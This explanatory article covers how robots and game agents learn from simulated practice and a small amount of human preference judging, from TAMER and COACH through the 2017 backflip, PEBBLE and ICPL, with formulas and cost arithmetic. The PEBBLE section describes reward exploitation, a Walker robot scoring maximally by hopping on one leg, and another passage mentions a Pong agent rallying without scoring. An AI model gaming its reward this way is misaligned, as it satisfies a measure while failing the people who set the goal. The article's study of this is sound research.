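# Training in accelerated simulation with little human judging time

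## How simulated experience and human judging time are counted

In accelerated simulation training, a machine learns a skill by practising almost entirely inside a computer program. The program runs faster than the real world, or in many copies at once, so the machine can collect weeks of practice in an afternoon. Meanwhile, a person judges a small sample of its behaviour. In the best-known case, from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 70 hours of simulated practice and under an hour of human judging.

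Human judgement is useful here because people can recognise a good backflip even though it is unclear how to write one down as a formula. The drawback is that the person never sees most of what the machine did. To weigh the benefit against the drawback, we have to count the simulated practice and the human judging time separately.

### Why reinforcement learning needs so much practice

These machines learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The program that acts is called the agent. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or the angles of a robot's joints. It then chooses an action using its policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions. A numerical reward scores what happened, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

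Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, write the policy as π(s, a), the probability of choosing action a in state s. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

This takes a lot of practice because each reward carries little information. If a game of Tetris ends badly, the score does not show which of the last hundred pieces was misplaced, so the learner needs many more games to tell good placements from bad. Modern systems also start from raw images and have to fit at least tens of thousands of network parameters from scratch. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, write that learning Atari video games takes tens of millions of frames. Ten million frames is about 46 hours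 of play at the console's 60 frames a second. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give a figure of hundreds or thousands of hours for deep reinforcement learning in general.

### Two ways to speed up practice

A simulator is a program that replaces the real world by computing what happens next when an agent acts. Its speed, called the real-time factor, is the number of simulated seconds that one copy produces per second of clock time. At a factor of 1 the simulation runs in real time, and below 1 it runs slower.

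Simulators are not always fast. *GRACE* (2026), a simulator for planning the paths of many robots in two dimensions, ran at about ten times real time with about 550 robots and at least real time with 2,500. *EVIS* (2026), which simulates a type of camera in a detailed warehouse scene, ran at between 0.11 and 1.20 times real time, depending on its settings. Adding objects to a scene also slows a simulator down. *Swarm-in-Blocks* (2025), a programming tool for drone swarms, ran more slowly relative to real time as the number of drones grew, and on one of the two test computers the simulation crashed at some number of drones above ten.

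The other way to gain speed is to run many copies of the simulation in parallel, each with its own robot, and use them all to train the same policy. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulation engine for surgical robots, reached 2.03 million steps a second on a single graphics processor with 8,192 copies of a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. When the task was to push a soft object, the engine reached at most 8,860 steps a second, and running more than about 512 copies did not make it faster.

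Simulated experience is the total simulated time in which a policy has acted, summed over all copies:

simulated experience = copies × real-time factor × clock time

In a hypothetical example, 4,096 simulated robots that each run at real-time speed for 15 minutes produce 4,096 × 1 × 0.25 hours = 1,024 hours of experience, or nearly 43 days.

The formula is exact, but its terms affect one another because the copies share one machine and learning also takes time. *FlashNav* (2026), a system for training robot navigation, increased its copies sixteenfold, from 64 to 1,024. The simulator alone produced 3.9 to 8.2 times as many steps per second, depending on the robot. Full training, which also has to run and update the policy, sped up only 1.69 times for the one robot measured, so each copy ran at roughly a tenth of its earlier speed. The formula should use the real-time factor measured during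 training with every copy running, because a figure for the simulator alone will overstate the experience.

Faster simulations can also be less accurate. *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026) describes a simplified model of sand that predicts a robot's walking and sinking to within 7% in two minutes of computing time. Models that track each grain take from 1.2 minutes to 19 days to predict them to within 5% in similar conditions.

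The reality gap is the set of differences between simulator and world that make a policy behave differently in each. A policy learns only from the physics its simulator computes, so anything the simulator leaves out can make the policy fail on a real machine. In the sand study, the simulated robot's speed varied more within each stride than the real robot's did, probably because the simulator ignored friction and inertia inside the motors. Timing can also be part of the gap. *RTNav* (2026) points to a standard navigation benchmark in which the simulated world stands still until the agent has chosen its next action, whereas the real world keeps moving while the agent decides.

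### Two meanings of "sample-efficient"

Researchers call a method sample-efficient when it learns from little data, but "sample" can mean two things. It usually means one step in the environment, as when Zhang and colleagues write that an agent may need millions of samples to learn a video game. When a human trainer is involved, it can also mean one human judgment. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) use both senses in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They aim to keep the number of human signals low, and then criticize the method of Christiano and colleagues for the millions of steps its agents take.

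That method uses simulated experience inefficiently, taking around 10 million simulator steps according to Warnell and colleagues. But it needs little human judging time, since people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Whether simulated steps or human judging time matters more depends on what each costs. On a physical robot, every step takes real time and wears out parts. In a simulator, steps are cheap, and human judging soon costs more than computing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day's training in their Atari experiments cost about $25 in computing, while five hours of human labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36. They concluded that further savings in human time were already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for their prices and tasks, but the balance would shift quickly if the judges had to be highly paid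 experts, such as surgeons.

### Judging time and judged share

Judging time is the time people spend evaluating behaviour. In the 2017 work the unit of evaluation was the comparison: a person watches two short clips and answers which shows the better behaviour. So

judging time = comparisons × seconds per comparison

The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took 3 to 5 seconds over an average comparison, with clips of 1 to 2 seconds.

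The judged share is the fraction of simulated experience that a person has actually seen and judged. If no clip appears twice, it is

judged share = 2 × comparisons × clip length ÷ simulated experience

Suppose the 4,096 hypothetical robots learn from a person who compares 1,000 pairs of 1.5-second clips, taking 4 seconds per pair. Judging time is then 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. The person sees 3,000 seconds of the robots' 1,024 hours of behaviour, so the judged share is about 0.08%. Dividing total experience by judging time gives about 920 hours of practice per hour of human work.

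A high ratio helps the budget, but it doesn't show whether the person reviewed the right 0.08% of the practice. The share also shrinks as practice grows. With ten times the practice and the same 1,000 comparisons, it would be 0.008%, even though the person did the same amount of work.

Judging time doesn't include the work of building the simulator and tuning the training procedure, which can take much longer. A claim that a robot learned something "from an hour of human time" nearly always means an hour of judging.

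### When the person had to watch

Before 2017, people usually trained an agent by human judgment by watching it act and reacting. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) gave this approach its standard form. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives a fuller account, in which people watched a program play Tetris and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program used the key presses to fit a model of the trainer, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval action a will earn in state s. It then chose the action with the highest prediction.

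The program did not have to add up future rewards, because the trainer had thought about consequences before pressing the key. This removed most of the difficulty of working out which action deserved the credit, so the agents learned very quickly. By the third game they cleared an average of 65.89 lines, when most of the other methods in the comparison had learned nothing. The other methods did better in the long run. A genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines a game after 3,000 games, whereas most of the human trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game, saying they did not think they could improve the agent further.

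Training in TAMER had to run slowly enough for a person to judge the agent's behavior. In Tetris, the agent took less than one action a second, and Knox and Stone let trainers adjust the speed during sessions of about 15 minutes. In a second task, a car that must rock its way out of a valley took an action every 150 milliseconds. That is too fast for a person to judge each action, so the program spread the credit for each key press over the actions of the preceding fraction of a second. Once the car was driving well, the trainers sped up the simulation and watched 50 runs to check that the car never got stuck. If it did, they slowed the simulation down again to correct it.

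MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, questioned what the key presses mean. They asked people online to train a virtual dog whose moves were scripted. People who had seen two rounds of bad behaviour gave a mediocre first step an average of 9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50. People who had seen mediocre behaviour gave the same step −18.3, and those who had seen good behaviour gave it −10.8. Trainers were grading improvement, so the same action can earn praise at one point in training and a scolding at another.

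Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Here Q is the total reward expected after taking action a, V is the total expected from the policy's usual behaviour, and A is how much better than usual the action was. With COACH, a real wheeled robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The trainer was one of the co-authors, who presumably knew better than most how to give feedback that suited the algorithm. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three plausible kinds of feedback, and proved that a modified version converges under all three.

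Arumugam and colleagues then extended COACH to deep networks and the three-dimensional game Minecraft. Their version, Deep COACH, received only screen pixels as input. It learned to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room and, in a second task, to patrol the room's edge clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 signals from the trainer.

Three things helped produce these impressive figures. The trainers had again co-written the paper. The part of the network that processes images had already learned from 10,000 pictures collected by an agent moving at random, so the human signals had to train only two small layers. Arumugam and colleagues also slowed the game, lengthening each tick of its clock from 50 milliseconds to 250 so that the trainer had time to react. That is a real-time factor of 0.2, so 15 minutes of training covered only 3 minutes of ordinary game time.

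The formulas show why this method is impractical for long training. A person who must react to everything can watch only one copy, and training runs only while that person is present. Clock time therefore equals judging time, and the ratio of experience to judging time equals the real-time factor, which is 1 for the wheeled robot and 0.2 in Minecraft. The 1,024 hours of the invented example would take one trainer about 26 working weeks of 40 hours at a factor of 1, and about two and a half years at Deep COACH's factor of 0.2. Christiano and colleagues also object that COACH's approach of learning only while a trainer gives feedback looks infeasible for Atari games, where a good policy can take thousands of hours to learn.

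Warnell and colleagues can fairly reply that live feedback may make the thousands of hours unnecessary. Deep TAMER, their deep-network version of TAMER, learned the Atari game Bowling from 15 minutes of feedback and a few thousand steps, on hardware no more powerful than a laptop, and it played better than its trainers. It also needed no simulator running in the background, which is an advantage for a robot that has none. But the result covers a single game, and the reply holds only where a trainer can tell within a few seconds whether an action was good. A backflip involves many joint movements that happen too fast to judge one by one, and a robot may fall over for many hours before it does anything that deserves positive feedback.

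TAMER already had most of the solution, which was a model that predicts a person's judgments. Such a model can keep producing judgments without the person present, for any number of copies and at any speed. Knox and Stone used theirs to pick the next action. Christiano and colleagues trained one on human comparisons between short clips and used its predictions as the reward for millions of steps of ordinary reinforcement learning that no person had to watch.

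## The 2017 backflip: 70 hours of practice and under an hour of judging

Hopper, a one-legged robot simulated in the MuJoCo physics simulator, learned the backflip. Researchers usually reward it for hopping forwards. In the video that OpenAI and DeepMind released in June 2017, it flips backwards, lands upright and repeats the flip.

### Practice, comparison and fitting run side by side

The method of Christiano and colleagues needs a policy and a reward model. The reward model, r̂(o, a), is a neural network that gives a number for taking action a after observation o. Three processes connect the two:

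1. Practice: the policy acts in the simulator, the reward model scores every step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total score.
2. Comparison: the program cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from the recorded practice, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. Fitting: the program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the person's choices, and passes the new version back to practice.

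The processes run asynchronously, so none waits for another. Hopper keeps practising with the newest version of the reward model while the person is deciding or away.

Nobody has to watch the practice, because the reward model scores the steps as fast as the simulator can run. The person's answers only have to keep the reward model accurate.

The reward changes during training, so a movement that scored well an hour ago may score badly after the next batch of answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy gradient methods, which gradually shift the policy's parameters towards higher reward and had already worked with changing rewards. They kept the usual settings, except that on the robot tasks they adjusted a bonus for trying more varied actions.

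### How choices become a reward

The person can answer that the left clip is better, the right clip is better, the two are tied, or they can't tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers and stores each of the others as two weights, μ(1) and μ(2). The weights are 1 and 0 if the person chose the left clip, 0 and 1 if they chose the right, and ½ each for a tie.

Fitting the reward model requires a formula that turns rewards into predicted choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The program adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² is then

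P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) ÷ [exp(Σ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) + exp(Σ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ))]

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. The fitting process searches for the reward model with the lowest cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions match the answers:

loss(r̂) = −Σ ( μ(1) log P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] + μ(2) log P̂[σ² ≻ σ¹] )

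where the sum runs over all the stored comparisons.

Suppose that in clip 1 Hopper tips backwards as it leaves the ground, and the predicted rewards add up to 2.0. In clip 2 it hops forwards, and they add up to 1.0. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. This comparison adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss if the person chooses clip 1, and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose clip 2.

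To reduce the loss, the program raises the predicted reward of the chosen clip relative to the other. The size of this adjustment equals the probability the model had given the answer the person did not choose. In the example, that is 0.27 if the person picks clip 1 and 0.73 if the person picks clip 2, so surprising answers change the model more. Nobody marks which moment made a clip better, but over hundreds of comparisons, movements that repeatedly appear in preferred clips end up with higher predicted rewards.

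People also make mistakes, even when one clip is plainly better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P̂ to 0.9P̂ + 0.05 and reduces the effect of a single mistake. If the summed rewards of two clips differ by 6, the original formula gives a 0.25% chance that a person picks the worse clip, and picking it by mistake adds 6.0 to the loss. With the adjustment, the chance is 5.2% and the mistake adds 2.95.

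Later research has questioned the step of adding up rewards over a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested an alternative in which people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. The two measures can rank clips differently when the clips start from different situations, as they nearly always did in 2017. A robot that recovers well from a bad position may collect little reward and still impress a judge. Regret predicted real people's choices better than summed reward did. The Atari judges in 2017 were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, which may have reduced the problem. Summed reward was still the most common assumption when *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) appeared, partly because it is simpler to work with.

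Rewarding single moments also limits what a person can teach. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), Hopper learned from 300 human comparisons to turn over twice in each jump. Unlike the single backflip of 2017, this required counting rotations, and Hopper failed to learn it from a reward model that could not count them because it scored each moment by itself.

### Which clips the person sees

Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models, together called an ensemble, and averaged their predictions. Each model learned from its own random sample of the stored answers, in which some answers appeared several times and others not at all. The program also held back about 37% of the data from each model to check that the model was not just memorising answers.

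The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, used all three models to predict the person's choice in each, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models give the first clip a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of winning, a preference for either clip counts heavily against at least one model. The program skips a pair if all three models give the first clip a 50% chance, because they agree, even though the outcome is just as uncertain.

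Christiano and colleagues called picking pairs by disagreement a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question. To test it, they replaced the person with a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons using the task's known reward. On some tasks, the method gave worse results than picking pairs at random.

The later evidence is also mixed. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, found that the effects of such design choices vary with the task. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used disagreement throughout because it had reliably produced the best policies among the methods compared. But in *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain pairs gave only a modest gain over choosing random ones on a simulated running robot. One possible reason for weak results,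 given in *PB$^2$* (2025), is that the models in an ensemble soon become too alike. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) report that disagreement is still the most common uncertainty-based method, but they propose a replacement because training several models takes so much computing.

These results suggest that choosing questions cleverly accounted for only a small part of the human time saved in 2017. Most of the saving came from using a reward model, since even with random questions a person would have judged only a small sample of the practice.

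On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons the person judged came from a policy that was still acting at random. The rate of questions then fell during training, reaching half its starting value after 2 million frames. The backflip used the same settings, so about 225 of its 900 comparisons would have shown Hopper flailing. Early answers give the policy a usable reward to start from, and later ones correct the reward model as new behaviour appears. The later answers are necessary. When the answers stopped early, an agent playing Pong learned to rally forever without trying to score.

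### What 900 comparisons covered

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports under an hour of judging and about 70 hours of practice. The simulation ran much faster than real time, but OpenAI did not say by how much. The researchers did the judging themselves, and they knew exactly how the algorithm would use their answers. There was no score for a good backflip, so the evidence of success is the video and the researchers' description of it.

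The 900 comparisons contain 1,800 clips. At 1 to 2 seconds each, the clips total 30 to 60 minutes, or 0.7% to 1.4% of the 70 hours. The clips in the robot experiments lasted 1.5 seconds, which gives 45 minutes, or about 1.1%. To finish within the hour, the judge had to average less than 4 seconds per comparison.

Christiano and colleagues also write that the method cuts the interaction needed by "roughly 3 orders of magnitude", or about a thousandfold. Judging 1% of interactions would be only a hundredfold saving, but the "less than 1%" mentioned earlier is consistent with the larger figure if the percentage refers to footage and the thousandfold cut refers to answers. Each answer covers two whole clips, and each clip contains dozens of steps that a person would otherwise have had to reward one by one.

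The table shows this calculation for the backflip and for the Atari tests, which ran for 50 million steps. It assumes that no clip appeared twice and that an Atari step lasted a fifteenth of a second, as it did in the clips.

| | Backflip | Atari tests |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 900 | 5,500 |
| Footage in the clips | 30–60 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Practice | about 70 hours | about 930 hours |
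| Judged share | 0.7–1.4% | 0.55% |
| Steps of practice per comparison | 2,800–11,200 | about 9,100 |

The bottom row shows a saving of three to four orders of magnitude, while the judged share stays near 1%. The phrase "less than 1%" is clearly accurate for the Atari tests but borderline for the backflip.

Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post on the work, write that a person has to review only around 0.1% of the behaviour. The conference website's abstract for the paper by Christiano and colleagues gives the same number. This third figure is harder to reconcile with the backflip, because 0.1% of the practice is about 4 minutes, while 1,800 clips of at least a second each take at least 30 minutes to watch. The figure may describe the thousandfold saving in answers, but it is too low as a share of what a person saw.

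The researchers taught two other behaviours in the same way. A two-legged simulated robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, again in under an hour. In the Atari driving game Enduro, where a player normally scores by overtaking, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars. It did this for much of the game but had trouble when the background changed. That agent practised for only 4 million frames, so its judged share was at least 1.6%. The share depends on the length of practice as well as the amount of judging.

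### Tests with hired judges

The backflip shows what the method can do when its inventors do the judging. Christiano and colleagues also tested it with hired contractors as the judges, on tasks with a known reward. The agent never saw that reward, but the researchers could use it to measure the result.

They also removed other clues to the goal. An episode in the simulator normally ends when a robot falls over, which is a hint that falling is bad, so they let the episodes continue. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

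The contractors received precise instructions. For Hopper's ordinary task, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They did not need to know anything about machine learning, but someone had already put the goal into words for them. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether people can apply a criterion quickly than of whether they can convey a goal that nobody can put into words.

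On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agents close to the results of ordinary training with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as a scripted teacher's to equally useful on most tasks, but they worked clearly better for a four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this was a better guide to walking than the small bonus for uprightness in the hand-written reward. With 1,400 scripted answers, the agents did slightly better on average than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the reward model assigned reward to movements that usually lead to success, so the policy got useful signals earlier.

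The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer scripted ones, perhaps because contractors made mistakes or disagreed with one another. They also worked at uneven hours, which could concentrate their answers in a few stretches of training.

Human judging helped most in Enduro. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so trial and error gets almost no reward to learn from. The contractors rewarded any progress towards another car, and the agent trained on their judgments did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's score.

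In Qbert, a game about changing the colour of blocks while avoiding enemies, the agent with human judges never got past the first level. With a scripted teacher, it eventually performed almost as well as with ordinary training, so the learning algorithm could handle the game. The agent with human judges probably failed because people found the 1.7-second clips confusing. A scripted teacher reads the reward directly, so tests that use one can miss problems that arise when people judge.

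Leike and colleagues write in their post that the method also failed completely in Breakout. In the paper, agents with scripted teachers reached 20 points in that game, and 50 when the teachers gave enough answers, though they never matched ordinary training. The post may be describing the run with human judges.

Each result with human judges comes from a single run, while the other curves average three runs on Atari and five on the robot tasks. A researcher did the judging for two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. Single runs are weak evidence in this field. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the method and reran the simplest task three times with settings that had already worked, but only one run succeeded (*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, 2018). The exact ranking of human and scripted answers on any one game is therefore less certain than the broad finding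 that people can train these agents, which is fairly safe because it rests on many tasks.

### Why the clips lasted one to two seconds

A longer clip gives more information per answer but takes longer to watch. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned much more from a comparison of two clips than from a comparison of two single frames, though less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a short clip, so in early trials, clips shorter than 1 to 2 seconds saved hardly any time. Above that length, the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip that did not waste the judge's effort on working out what was happening.

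Adikari and colleagues later found that clip length mattered more than which pairs the program chose. With 300 comparisons per teacher, clips of 50 steps gave better final results than clips of 35 steps or a single step, although the shorter clips did better early on. Their teachers were scripted, so the experiment measured how useful each comparison was but not the extra time a person would need to judge a longer clip. The best length may also depend on the task. In Qbert, a clip long enough to show a hop may be too short to show whether the hop was a good idea.

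The researchers asked for comparisons for a similar reason. They found it much easier to say consistently which of two clips was better than to give each a consistent score. On the robot tasks, training the reward model to predict comparisons also worked far better than training it to predict exact totals, because the size of the rewards varies so much. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better.

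### What the hour cost and what it left out

OpenAI compared the hour of judging with the obvious alternative, which was to write a reward by hand. That took two hours. The result multiplies the speed of Hopper's backward rotation by a factor that grows with its height, the work its motors do and its backward speed:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor work + 0.05 × backward speed)

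Hopper did learn to flip with this formula, which shows that a backflip can be specified by hand, but OpenAI judged the movement much less elegant than the one learned from human choices between clips. Part of the reason may be that the formula has no term for landing well. This is a single comparison in which the researchers judged elegance themselves, and a difference of one hour would not by itself justify a new method. The stronger argument for the method is that people can choose between clips without knowing which sensor readings make up a backflip.

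The earlier estimate of $25 for computing and $36 for labour in the Atari tests assumes about 5,000 answers and a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, at about $700 a month. At the same minimum wage, paying someone to watch all 930 hours of play would have cost about $6,700, so the reward model had already removed nearly all of the labour cost. The conference version of Christiano and colleagues' paper omits both the estimate and the conclusion they had drawn from it.

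Neither figure includes the work of getting the system to run. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes RL-Teacher, a released version of the software with fewer than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the learning agents. But getting the method to work takes more effort than that length suggests. Rahtz expected to rebuild it in three months of spare time, but needed eight months and about $850 of computing. One fault in how the program scaled its images and rewards took a couple of months to find, because the reward model still predicted choices accurately while the policy failed to learn. Making the system work on even a simple task took four times as long as writing the first version.

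The hour of judging was already among the smaller expenses of repeating the backflip. Researchers still reduced it, and a later method called PEBBLE taught a backflip with about 50 comparisons.

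## From 900 comparisons to about 50: PEBBLE and ICPL

In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) taught a simulated Hopper to do a backflip from 50 human comparisons, down from the 900 used for the first backflip four years earlier. At the 2017 contractors' pace, judging 50 comparisons takes about three or four minutes.

Like the 2017 method, PEBBLE trains a reward model on human comparisons of clips. The main differences are what the policy does before the first comparison and how PEBBLE uses past experience.

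### How PEBBLE gets more out of each answer

The first clips in 2017 showed a policy acting at random. If Hopper twitches on the floor in both clips, the judge has little to choose between, and the answer hardly improves the reward model. PEBBLE therefore starts with a period of practice that has no task and no judge. The policy earns reward only for reaching states unlike those it has already been in:

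r_int(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

Here s is the robot's current state (its position and movement), s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th closest state stored so far, and ‖ ‖ is the distance between the two. If Hopper has lain on its side hundreds of times, the k-th closest match to that position might be only 0.1 away, so the reward is log 0.1 = −2.3. For a position in mid-air whose k-th closest match is 2.0 away, the reward is log 2.0 = 0.7. Training on this reward therefore shifts the policy towards rare positions. After 10,000 steps of this training, the first clips show more varied movement, so the judge has differences to compare.

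The second change concerns old experience. The policy gradient methods of 2017 learn only from fresh practice and then throw it away. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores every step in a memory called a replay buffer and learns from random samples of it many times over. The algorithm uses the same expected totals, Q and V, as COACH, and fits Q by reducing the error

(Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′))²

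where r is the stored reward and s′ is the next state.

The rewards stored with old steps go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 to a step in which Hopper leans forward, and a later version gives the same step 0.1. If 0.8 stays in the buffer, Q will keep overestimating the value of leaning forward. So whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE runs the new version over the whole buffer and replaces every stored reward. This relabelling needs no new simulation, and it lets each batch of answers correct the rewards for all earlier steps.

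Lee and colleagues tested the two changes on a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk from 1,400 answers. Relabelling improved the results considerably, and exploration improved them further. Exploration also helped the 2017 method, which they had rebuilt, on two of three tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on the rest of PEBBLE.

PEBBLE usually picks the pairs of clips whose predicted outcome is closest to 50:50, including pairs the 2017 program would have skipped because its three models agreed. For the four-legged robot, this worked better than choosing pairs at random, but it made no difference for two simpler robots.

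The best measure of the reduction in answers comes from tests with a known reward, which Lee and colleagues repeated ten times. With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE did as well as the same learning algorithm trained directly on the true reward. Even with 2,100 answers, the rebuilt 2017 method did worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE clearly needs fewer answers, but these tests don't show an eighteenfold reduction. The two backflips had different judges and learning algorithms, and nobody scored either of them.

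PEBBLE also needs much less practice, so a larger share of it is judged. In the tests on the two simpler robots, the program generated 140 questions every 20,000 steps, reaching 1,400 questions after about 200,000 steps. Each question showed two clips of 50 steps. If no clips overlapped, the questions covered 140,000 steps, or 70% of the practice up to that point, compared with about 1% for the 2017 backflip. The share falls as the policy keeps practising after the last question.

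### What people taught it

Lee and colleagues judged the backflip themselves, from one-second clips. They used another 50 comparisons to teach a simulated cart to swing a pole, and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Each experiment took at most an hour of human time. They also got the same robot to wave different legs and to spin in either direction. This is good evidence that their answers controlled the behaviour, since exploration alone would not make the robot wave whichever leg they chose. As in 2017, though, the judges had invented the method, and the results are videos without scores.

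PEBBLE's most useful experiment involved Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. When trained on the task's hand-written reward, Walker earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. This is reward exploitation, meaning behaviour that scores well on the training reward but is not what people wanted.

The formula for that reward, which Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write out in full, shows how this can happen:

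reward = standing × (5 × speed + 1) ÷ 6

The standing term depends on the height and uprightness of the torso, and the speed term rises from 0 to 1 as the robot approaches one metre per second. Both terms can reach 1 however the legs move, so hopping upright at that speed gets the same reward as walking normally.

Lee and colleagues then trained a separate Walker from 200 human comparisons, and it walked on both legs. People could express something the formula left out without working out how to measure it. The fault was also easy to see, because an idle leg shows up in a one-second clip and the judges presumably knew to look for it.

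### Why scripted teachers make methods look better

Most published results in this field come from scripted teachers, which answer instantly and for free, so researchers can repeat an experiment ten times and measure the result exactly. In PEBBLE's tests on a simulated robot arm, scripted teachers gave between 2,500 and 50,000 answers per task. At 4 seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person nearly 56 hours.

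A scripted teacher also judges clips better than a person does, in ways that affect how many comparisons are needed. It can distinguish two clips whose rewards differ by a tiny amount, whereas a person may see no difference. It is unaffected by fatigue or by confusing clips like those people had trouble judging in Qbert. It also compares clips by their summed reward, exactly as the reward model assumes, while people do so only roughly.

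A method tuned on perfect answers can fail when even a few answers are wrong. Cao and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press a button, using a scripted teacher programmed to give some wrong answers. When 10% of the answers were wrong, an existing preference method, Meta-Reward-Net, succeeded in 16% of attempts, and at 15% it succeeded in 2.3%. Training on the true reward gave 100% success. For comparison, the share of random answers assumed in 2017 would make about 5% of answers wrong.

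The number of scripted answers therefore usually underestimates how many a person would have to give, except when the known reward is a poor guide to the desired behavior. For example, a scripted teacher using Walker's reward would not have steered the agent away from walking on one leg.

### ICPL: a language model writes the reward

PEBBLE's reward model starts out knowing nothing about running or jumping. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *ICPL*, tried to save human answers by starting from what a language model already knows. ICPL stands for In-Context Preference Learning, and it works in rounds:

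1. The language model, a version of GPT-4, receives a description of the task and the simulator's code for it. It writes six reward functions as short programs, and replaces any that don't run.
2. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each reward function, and the simulator makes a video of each finished policy.
3. A person picks the best and the worst video.
4. The language model receives the two reward functions behind those videos, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It also receives the winners of earlier rounds and a description of how they differ. It then writes six new functions based on the better one.

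The language model's parameters stay fixed. All the information about the person's preferences is in the text it receives, which is what "in-context" means.

In one run, the task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The best reward function of the first round gave half its weight to speed and the rest to staying near a target speed and moving smoothly. Over the next three rounds, the weight on speed rose to 0.8. In the fifth round, the language model reduced it to 0.7 and added a reward for staying upright. The humanoid's score rose from 5.80 to 8.23 over the five rounds. People can read these changes, which is an advantage over a neural-network reward model.

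### Where the 49 comparisons come from

Yu and colleagues convert the person's choices into pairwise comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes 5 comparisons, because each one eliminates a video. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes 4 more. Five rounds therefore take 5 × 9 = 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall best from the five winners takes another 4, which makes 49. For K videos a round and N rounds, the formula is

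comparisons = 2N(K − 1) − 1

The person actually enters only 11 choices: a best and a worst in each round, and a final winner.

Picking the worst videos takes 20 of the 49 comparisons, and it is unclear how much these bad examples help. When Yu and colleagues left them out, together with the history of earlier rounds, the score hardly changed on Ant, the four-legged robot. It rose slightly on a task with a simulated hand and fell by half on one where an arm opens a cabinet.

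### How much the preferences added

The main result is for Ant, which has to run forward as fast as it can. ICPL scored 12.04 with 49 comparisons, and PEBBLE scored 8.54 with 15,000. A program made the choices in both cases. Yu and colleagues also recruited five volunteers to do the judging for ICPL on five tasks they had no experience of. The table, in which higher scores are better, compares these results with the language model's scores when it wrote the same number of reward functions without feedback.

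| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 scripted answers | Language model, no feedback | ICPL, scripted choices | ICPL, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: run forward | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid: run forward | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
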